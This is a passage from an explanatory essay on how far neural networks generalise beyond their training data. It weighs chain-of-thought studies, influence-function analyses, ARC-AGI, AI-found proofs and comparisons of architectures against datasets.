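The new formula also improved small language models trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. It lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by about 10% both on text from the same source and on Wikipedia. The equal gains suggest that the models got better at fitting language in general rather than at extrapolating specifically.

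### Is step-by-step reasoning a mirage?

Language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, asked whether these steps are reasoning or an imitation of steps in the training data. To know exactly what the data contained, they trained transformers from scratch on two operations applied to strings of letters. "Replace" swaps each letter for the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and "move" puts the first letter at the end. Replacing and then moving turns APPLE into NCCYR and then into CCYRN. The network has to write both the intermediate string and the answer.

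On combinations of operations from the training data, the networks got every new string right. On new combinations they almost never got the whole chain right:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace–move, move–replace, move–move | replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
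| replace–move | move–replace | 0% | 100% |
| move–replace | replace–move | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the networks carried out the first operation correctly and then continued as they would for a similar combination from training. In the last two, they wrote the intermediate string for the order they had learned instead of the order in the instruction. They still got the right answer because the two operations give the same result in either order.

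Networks trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Inserting a meaningless token into the question lowered accuracy too. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends in networks with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and in two existing language models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights that they fine-tuned on the task. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

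The experiment shows convincingly that fluent steps can be unsound. But the training data fit more than one rule. In the first row of the table, "move" as a first step was always followed by "replace", so the data fit "after moving, always replace" as well as "follow the instruction". Marcus's networks faced the same problem with a last digit that was always 0. Training on only three combinations did little to make a network treat the two operations as independent parts. Lake and Baroni's transformer, whose training required it to recombine words in thousands of ways, did learn to do so.

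In the same study, the networks quickly learned the new combination when fine-tuning included a tiny share of the unseen cases, about 0.015%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks depend on similar patterns in the data. It also suggests that the networks had already learned most of what they needed, since a lookup table would gain almost nothing from so few examples.

The paper also has a theorem, which bounds the expected error on the test by

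training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. An unseen combination never occurs in training, so Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. But the error can't exceed B in any case. The theorem therefore allows a network to fail on new combinations, and equally allows it to succeed. Nor do the experiments support the suggestion that the data matter rather than the architecture, since every network was a transformer.

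Much larger models, meanwhile, have produced results that are hard to reconcile with a general claim of brittleness. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that Apple researchers reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models on some puzzles, and that such models soon afterwards reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt.

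### Documents that show the method

Ruis and colleagues looked for the training documents that influenced particular answers from two of the company Cohere's language models, which have 7 and 35 billion weights. They had access to the training text. For each of 80 questions per model, they estimated how much each of 5 million documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. Half the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half required simple mathematics, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7.

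The researchers used influence functions because retraining a model without each document in turn would have taken an infeasible amount of computation. Influence functions compare the gradient for the answer with the gradient for the document, much as the tangent kernel does, but they use only the trained weights and correct for how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question:

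| Model | Factual questions with the answer in those documents | Reasoning questions with the answer in those documents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed a method instead. Documents with the formula for the slope of a line through two points, or a program to calculate it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, even though the numbers were different. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had little influence.

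So these models probably weren't looking up the answers to their sums. But they were still close to their training data in another sense, because they applied familiar methods to new numbers. The questions were also easy for the models, since the researchers chose only types that they got right at least 80% of the time.

The main weakness is that 5 million documents are a small sample of the training text. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have relied on rare documents outside the sample, but they think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. The method also leaves out the network's attention layers and ignores the later fine-tuning.

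### Puzzles designed to be new

Chollet, who expects networks to succeed only near their training examples, published a test of this in 2019. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rule varies from puzzle to puzzle, and the organizers keep some puzzles secret.

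GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored about 5% on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new tasks. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts. It had also included many of the public puzzles in the training data. The jump in scores is therefore better evidence about the effects of training and computation than about those of architecture. Chollet and his colleagues have since released harder versions, including ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver has to discover the rules of small games by playing them.

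A high score can also have an unexpected cause. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. For example, a horse in the early 1900s seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of people who knew the answer. Open problems in mathematics are a useful check against such cues because nobody knows the answers.

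### Proofs that nobody had written

In October 2026, AI refuted two conjectures that computer scientists had relied on for years. The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps, and the conjecture was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. The second was that no method for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a road network could lower the exponent below 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents methods that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively. The importance of the result is theoretical, since for a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, the first method reduces the number of steps by only about 1%.

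An internal model at Anthropic found the proof. Alman and Williams simplified it, added references to earlier work, and replaced a randomized algorithm with one that makes no random choices. Most of the ideas in the proof were already known. It adapts Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying matrices to compute only the entries it needs, then uses known links between that task and the two problems.

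Williams had thought of the approach years before, and she and a student, Shyan Akmal, had tried it with other matrix identities, none of which worked. Williams argues that the internal model was unnecessary, because two short prompts to a publicly available Claude model would have been enough, given Akmal's notes and Coppersmith's paper. But she wrote the first prompt after seeing the finished proof, and it specified which approach to combine with which paper, which was a large part of the discovery.

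Later that month, AI helped to overturn the exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI announced a refutation and Anthropic followed with its own, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. An internal Claude model produced the method in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies also supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

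The invariant subspace problem was open for decades. A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors, as a matrix does. In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every operator maps some line into itself. The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles behave as usual, also maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. In December 2026 an internal Claude model found an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) records an outside check in which three separate programs accepted the Lean proof.

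People and models sometimes work together more closely. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he said he had found "working with Claude", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, and we can't tell from this description which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude.

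### How far were the proofs from the training text?

These results refute the plain form of the claim that language models succeed only on cases resembling their training text. A model limited in that way should have failed on these problems, because the answers weren't in the text and experts had often written in favor of the opposite answer. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note from two years earlier that describes the 3SUM and shortest-path conjectures as widely believed, a belief the note's author shared. Copying the most common opinion would therefore have given the wrong answer on 3SUM. Two papers from 2023 had claimed that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, the opposite of what Claude proved.

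The individual steps of the 3SUM proof were largely familiar, and the invariant subspace problem had precedents too, since Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without invariant subspaces in more general spaces in the 1980s. One could therefore argue that the models went beyond their training data only in how they combined known steps, as image generators do with patches. But the parts of a valid proof must fit together much more strictly than the parts of a picture, because one false step invalidates a proof, while a picture of a shirt with three sleeves can still be mostly good. Human mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques. If success near the training data includes new proofs of open problems, being confined to it is not a serious limitation.

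The proofs also don't show how reliable the models are. Companies announce the problems their models solve and say much less about failed attempts, while controlled studies count every failure. A model could therefore settle a famous question and still make the kinds of mistakes that Zhao and colleagues measured.

### Sutton's argument about discovery

In a June 2026 talk, Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, argued that generative AI trained only by supervised learning cannot make genuine discoveries. Supervised learning means training on examples with correct outputs, such as text with its next word. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) notes that he called the claim "new and possibly controversial" and applied it to every large language model trained this way.

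Sutton divides discovery into producing different ideas (variation), testing them (evaluation) and keeping the ones that work (selective retention). According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he accepts that generative models produce variation but thinks they can't tell which of their new ideas are good, so they lose the valuable ones.

He exempts systems that test their own output. His examples of true discovery include AlphaGo, which can evaluate whether a move raises its chance of winning, AlphaProof, whose mathematical steps a computer can check, and Claude Code, whose programs either run correctly or fail. The Context argues that these examples undercut his verdict on language models. Claude Code is a language model with tools and further training, so the limit applies to one way of training and using such models.

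The reply is right about systems like those that produced the proofs, but it doesn't refute Sutton's main point. Those systems combine a language model with reinforcement learning, long reasoning and checking, so their success doesn't show that a model trained only to predict text could have done the same.

Sutton's argument also differs from the claim that networks only interpolate. A checker can reject a bad proof, but it can't make a good one likely to appear. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with 10 plausible options at each. A program that chose at random would find the right sequence once in 10^50 attempts. A model that gave the right option a probability of 80% at every step would find it about once in 70,000, which is few enough for a computer to check. Most of the improvement comes from what the model has learned about which steps are promising, and it has to apply this to a problem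 nobody has solved.

Reinforcement learning further complicates the comparison with the training text. The model tries thousands of problems, and training reinforces the solutions that pass a check, so the model learns from solutions that no person wrote. A proof far from anything in the human text may be much closer to the model's own earlier solutions.

For these reasons, the proofs can't show how much the transformer's architecture contributed. To find out, researchers would have to give a different architecture the same text, the same reinforcement learning and the same amount of time to reason, then compare the problems each solved.

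## How much of the credit belongs to the data and not the architecture?

Researchers have run smaller versions of that comparison, and in several of them the architecture made surprisingly little difference. Some people who build these systems credit the data with nearly everything. James Betker (2023) argued this in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, based on a year of training generative models at OpenAI. Betker wrote that networks with enough weights and training time all converge "to the same point" if they share a dataset, and that large convolutional image generators, for example, produce the same images as transformer-based ones. Betker concluded that the dataset and "nothing else" determines a model's behaviour.

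In a 2024 essay, *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Zack Davis put the idea even more briefly as "the model is the dataset". Davis was arguing against people who try to predict what a network will do from its loss function alone. If we fit a line to some points by minimizing squared error, the line doesn't contain the idea of squared error, and its position depends on the points. That is right, but the fit also depends on someone's choice of a line rather than a curve.

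A commenter on the essay replied that no theory yet predicts what networks do on new examples, because nobody has found the right definition of simplicity. The exclusive or of a few unknown bits in a long string has a very short description, yet it is extremely hard for networks to learn. Scientists failed for decades to solve protein folding, but networks learned it from noisy data.

Betker's post contains no measurements, and the conditions it states, enough weights and training time, are too weak. Diffusion models that met them would all agree, but only because they would all copy their training images. Levine and Weiss's U-Nets didn't agree, even though they were trained on the same faces. The claim is more plausible for very large datasets, where training ends long before copying begins.

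### Llama and Mamba on the same curve

The best test of Betker's claim so far is *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which compares more than 6,000 language model checkpoints, or copies of a model saved during training. It plots each checkpoint's loss on general web text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions, mostly about common sense and school science. As a model trains, both losses fall and its checkpoints trace a curve. A model retrained with one thing changed follows either the same curve or a new one.

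Changing the training text produced a different curve. Even removing duplicates from one large text collection shifted the curve slightly. The curve barely moved when the architecture changed from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Model size, the length of text the model reads at once and the optimizer settings had little or no effect.

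So two models with the same training text and the same loss on general text will probably do about equally well on such questions. But this comparison holds the loss fixed, so an architecture that needed ten times as much computation to reach that loss could still have checkpoints on the same curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also suggest that today's common architectures may have similar inductive biases. The questions were in ordinary English, which the training text covers well, whereas the large differences that Delétang and colleagues found between architectures appeared on strings longer than any in training.

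### Replacing convolution with 12 million photographs

A harder test is to remove the structure that suits a network to its data. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer receives the whole image, and nothing in the architecture encodes which pixels are neighbours. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) tested how well such networks could perform on photographs. Some of the training runs used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images and crops.

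| Network | Training images | Augmentation | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 50,000 | no | 58.1% |
| Fully connected | 50,000 | yes | 75.4% |
| Fully connected, deeper | 12 million others, then the 50,000 | yes | 94.2% |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 50,000 | yes | 93.2% |

Averaging the deeper network's answers over 100 crops of each test image raised its accuracy to 95.5%. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can make up for a bad inductive bias, but this took about 240 times as many images. Even with the averaging, the fully connected network reached only 51.5% on ImageNet, compared with 69.7% for ResNet18, which also had the advantage of sharper images.

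The best way to divide extra computation between weights and examples also differed. For transformers, engineers usually increase both at the same rate, so with 100 times the computation they use ten times as many of each. For the fully connected networks, the best split of the same increase was about five times as many weights and 20 times as many examples.

A more recent study shows the gap without the extra photographs. Zhouluo (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, trained several networks on parts of CIFAR-10, without augmentation:

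| Network | Test accuracy, 5,000 images | Test accuracy, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 43% | 55% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 56% | 77% |
| ResNet-18 | 64% | 86% |
| ResNet-152 | 59% | 86% |

The fully connected network fitted more than 97.5% of the full training set, so it had enough capacity. ResNet-18 did better with 5,000 images than the fully connected network with 50,000. Extra inputs describing local patterns at different scales raised the fully connected network's accuracy from 55% to 61%. The same inputs slightly lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, which can already extract such patterns itself.

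Zhouluo ran each experiment only once and reported the best test accuracy reached during training, which slightly inflates every network's score. ResNet-18 also has residual connections, normalization and five times as many weights, so the gap can't be attributed to convolution alone. But ResNet-152, which has five times as many weights as ResNet-18, did no better overall, whereas training on more images improved every network.

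### Convolution against attention

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine them with attention, have less structure designed for images than convolutional networks do. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reported that vision transformers needed a half to a quarter of the computation that residual convolutional networks did to reach the same performance. Many researchers concluded that built-in structure becomes a handicap once there is enough data.

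Better convolutional networks weakened that conclusion. The redesigned networks in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) matched or beat transformers of similar size when both were trained on the same large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained a convolutional network on about 4 billion labelled images. After fine-tuning, it reached 90.3% accuracy on ImageNet, while a transformer trained with similar computation reached 90.2%.

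Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that computation and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, by which they mean one that can represent complicated enough functions and through which gradients pass stably. The second requirement excludes many architectures, including the deep plain networks that got worse as engineers added layers. The result supports Betker's claim for the designs that remain.

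Architecture can affect how much data a network needs. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and reached 88.56% accuracy on ImageNet. A vision transformer with 2.3 times as many weights reached 88.55% after training on 23 times as much data.

### More varied pictures, not just more pictures

So far the test images have resembled the training images. Data also seem to explain the success of CLIP, a model from OpenAI, on images that don't. CLIP learned from 400 million images and their captions. Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in nearly the same way. CLIP models lose only about 6 and also do unusually well on sketches and objects seen from odd angles.

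Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Networks that are more accurate on ImageNet usually do better on unusual images too, so the team measured how far each model's accuracy on unusual images exceeded what its ImageNet accuracy would predict. They call this difference "effective robustness".

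To test the effect of language, researchers recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one model on the captions and another on the usual class labels. Neither was more robust than the other. They then took about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, on which CLIP training does produce robust models, and trained a network mainly on the images alone, using the text only to find class names in a small share of the captions. The network's average accuracy on the unusual images was 18.8%, close to CLIP's 19.9%, and its effective robustness was similar.

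The number of images wasn't the cause either, since earlier studies had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore credit the greater diversity of CLIP's training images. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reviews later work that supports them, in which extensive experiments found that comparisons of robustness are misleading unless the models share a training set.

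Fang and colleagues mostly varied the data and the training method. For architecture, they rely on CLIP's developers, who found that it made no difference to robustness among the networks those developers tested. The diverse training images may also have made the test images less new, since pictures from the web probably include many sketches.

### The rotation argument

The strongest theoretical case for architecture is a proof that fully connected networks need vastly more examples than convolutional ones to learn some tasks. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that a wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one, so the difference must come from the effect of training on each architecture.

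Suppose we apply the same rotation to every training and test input. A unit in the first layer computes the dot product w·x, which stays the same if w rotates along with x. Weights drawn from a normal distribution are equally likely to point in any direction, so the rotated starting weights are as likely as the original ones. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the rotated training inputs to w, so w keeps the same rotation throughout training. The network therefore makes the same predictions as before, with the same probabilities. If it can learn a task from n examples, it can also learn any rotated version from n examples.

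An example from the paper shows why this is a drawback. Each input is a list of 1,000 numbers, all zero except for one that is 1 or −1, and the correct answer is that number's sign. After 400 training examples, at least 600 positions have held only zeros. If a new input has a 1 in one of these positions, flipping the sign of that position turns the 1 into −1 and leaves the training data unchanged. The argument covers mirror images like this one as well as rotations, so each answer must be equally likely for both inputs, and the network is guessing. A network with one shared weight, w·(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀), starting from w = 0, learns the task from a single example.

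In the main theorem, each input is a list of 2d random numbers, and the task is to decide whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second. Specifying a rotation in d dimensions takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers, and each yes/no label provides at most one bit. From this, Li and colleagues prove that a fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples. A two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't grow with d, but it can add up the squares within each half from the start, so it only has to learn how to compare two totals. In their experiments, convolutional networks also did better than fully connected ones when the inputs were CIFAR photographs and the task was to compare two colour channels.

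The d² result covers ordinary gradient descent but not Adam, whose rescaling treats some directions differently from others. Even with Adam, reordering the pixels makes no difference to a fully connected network. Li and colleagues use this to prove a weaker result for the task of telling two adjacent white pixels from two with a gap between them. In a row of 100,000 pixels, a fully connected network needs at least 10,000 examples to reach 25% error. A convolutional network that fits nine examples has a 99% chance of classifying every image correctly, however long the row.

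*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of convolution's small windows from that of its shared weights. In the paper's task, a signal can appear in any of k patches, each made of d numbers. Ignoring constant factors, when k = 100 and d = 10, a convolutional network needs about 110 examples, a network with windows but separate weights for each patch needs at least 1,000, and a fully connected network needs at least 100,000.

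### Physics from unfamiliar starting points

Simulations of physical systems allow a cleaner test of extrapolation, because researchers can change the starting conditions while keeping the laws the same. In *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026) trained five kinds of network on at most 100 simulations per system. Each network received seven successive frames and predicted the next change, then used its own predictions as inputs for 100 steps.

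In one system, two chemicals react and spread, forming patterns. The training simulations started from random disturbances, and the test simulations started from lines or blobs. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error of a convolutional U-Net was 0.028 for familiar starts and about 0.04 for both new kinds. A vision transformer's error was 9 for familiar starts and 67 and 206 for the new ones, so its predictions had diverged. An operator network, which combines information from the whole image as waves, and a transformer designed for physics also failed on the new starts.

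On a second system, which describes defects spreading through a crystal, most networks trained on crowded pictures captured the main behaviour when tested on a few isolated loops. The U-Net came close to its best accuracy with only about 20 simulations, while the transformers and the operator network benefited more from additional ones.

The simulated worlds wrap around at their edges, and Nguyen and Sandfeld built this into every network except the plain vision transformer, which makes the vision transformer's failure less informative. The transformers and the operator network also struggled with the familiar chemical patterns, so their failures on new ones aren't purely failures to extrapolate. But the other convolutional network in the study did well on both systems, which suggests convolution helped.

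Convolution isn't always enough, though. In Wei, Ooi and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (2026), the errors of a U-Net and an operator network grew by orders of magnitude when another pair of reacting chemicals started from geometric patterns instead of random noise. The error of Wei and colleagues' own method rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046. For each new case, their method refits the network's last layer so that the output obeys the known equations, which supply information that was in neither the training data nor the architecture.

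Wei and colleagues chose their network from 200 candidate architectures. The candidates that fitted the training data most closely did not perform best on held-out cases.

### What more data can and cannot fix

These results conflict less than they seem to, because architecture has two separate effects. It influences how many examples a network needs in the region that the data cover and what the network returns outside that region. The task with 1,000 positions shows both. If each training example uses a random position, about 37% of positions are still unseen after 1,000 examples, but only 0.7% after 5,000. The fully connected network catches up with the network that shares a weight, so a comparison made after 5,000 examples would show almost no effect of architecture.

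If the source of the examples always has a zero in the last position, as in Marcus's experiment, a million more examples from that source won't help a fully connected network learn to handle other values in that position, but one example from another source with a nonzero value there will.

The experiments fit this pattern fairly well. Bachmann and colleagues added millions of photographs like those in the test, and the fully connected network caught up. Delétang and colleagues trained on an unlimited supply of short strings, but the architectures still differed on long ones. CLIP's effective robustness improved with images from a more varied source, but not with more images from the same source. When Betker and others find that architecture hardly matters, they are mostly looking at outputs that a huge dataset covers well.

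### Building a symmetry into the data

An engineer who knows that position doesn't matter can also put that knowledge into the data, through data augmentation. In the task with 1,000 positions, moving the non-zero number of one example to every position gives 1,000 examples. A fully connected network trained on all of them learns what the shared weight learned from one. The extra examples contain no new observations. They express the same assumption as the shared weight, so it would be misleading to credit their effect to the data rather than the architecture.

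Bachmann and colleagues call augmentation an "indirect inductive bias", and it was essential to their result. A fully connected network trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, with augmentation, scored 75.4% on CIFAR-10, while one that first trained on 12 million photographs without augmentation scored 69.9%. With augmentation, the networks also learned weights concentrated on small areas of the image, more like those of a convolutional network.

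*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared two transformers on simulations of solid objects that fall and collide. If the whole scene rotates, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction rotates with it. One transformer had this equivariance built in, and the other did not. With limited data, the equivariant transformer was more accurate, but the ordinary one closed the gap when it trained for long enough on randomly rotated copies of the data.

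When data were practically unlimited and computation was the constraint, the equivariant network stayed ahead by about the same margin at every compute budget over a thousandfold range. Even so, some prominent projects have used augmentation instead. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model that predicts protein structures, has no built-in rotational symmetry because its developers had found no benefit from including it.

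A network that learns a symmetry from altered copies of its training data (augmentation) usually learns it only approximately. In *SEIS* (2026), augmentation raised one measure of equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) found that augmentation helped networks handle objects that change size independently within a scene, but not reliably.

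A learned symmetry can also weaken outside the training data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how consistently image networks responded to small shifts. The amount of data, the size of the model and the training method mattered more than an architectural change designed to improve consistency. But the networks were less consistent on test images than on training images, and least consistent on unusual ones. Convolutional networks and vision transformers lost about the same amount of consistency. As with the image generators, the symmetry built into convolutional networks is only approximate in practice.

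### Why a fair comparison is hard

Even when researchers change only the architecture, the comparison can be unfair, because settings that suit one architecture can handicap another. Bachmann and colleagues' fully connected networks did better with very large batches, whereas convolutional networks often do worse with them, so any shared batch size favours one side. Nguyen and Sandfeld used the same optimizer settings for all their networks, which may have caused some of the transformers' failures. Tuning each network separately avoids this problem, but researchers may put more effort into tuning their own design. Many early comparisons with vision transformers used the original residual network from 2015, without later improvements.

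Even computation is hard to equalize between architectures. Brehmer and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, but two of their networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. They also found that the best split of computation between a larger network and longer training differed between their two architectures. Smith and colleagues estimated that their convolutional network took about 110,000 core-hours on Google's newer chips, against 120,000 for the comparable transformer, but about 250,000 against 210,000 on the older chips.
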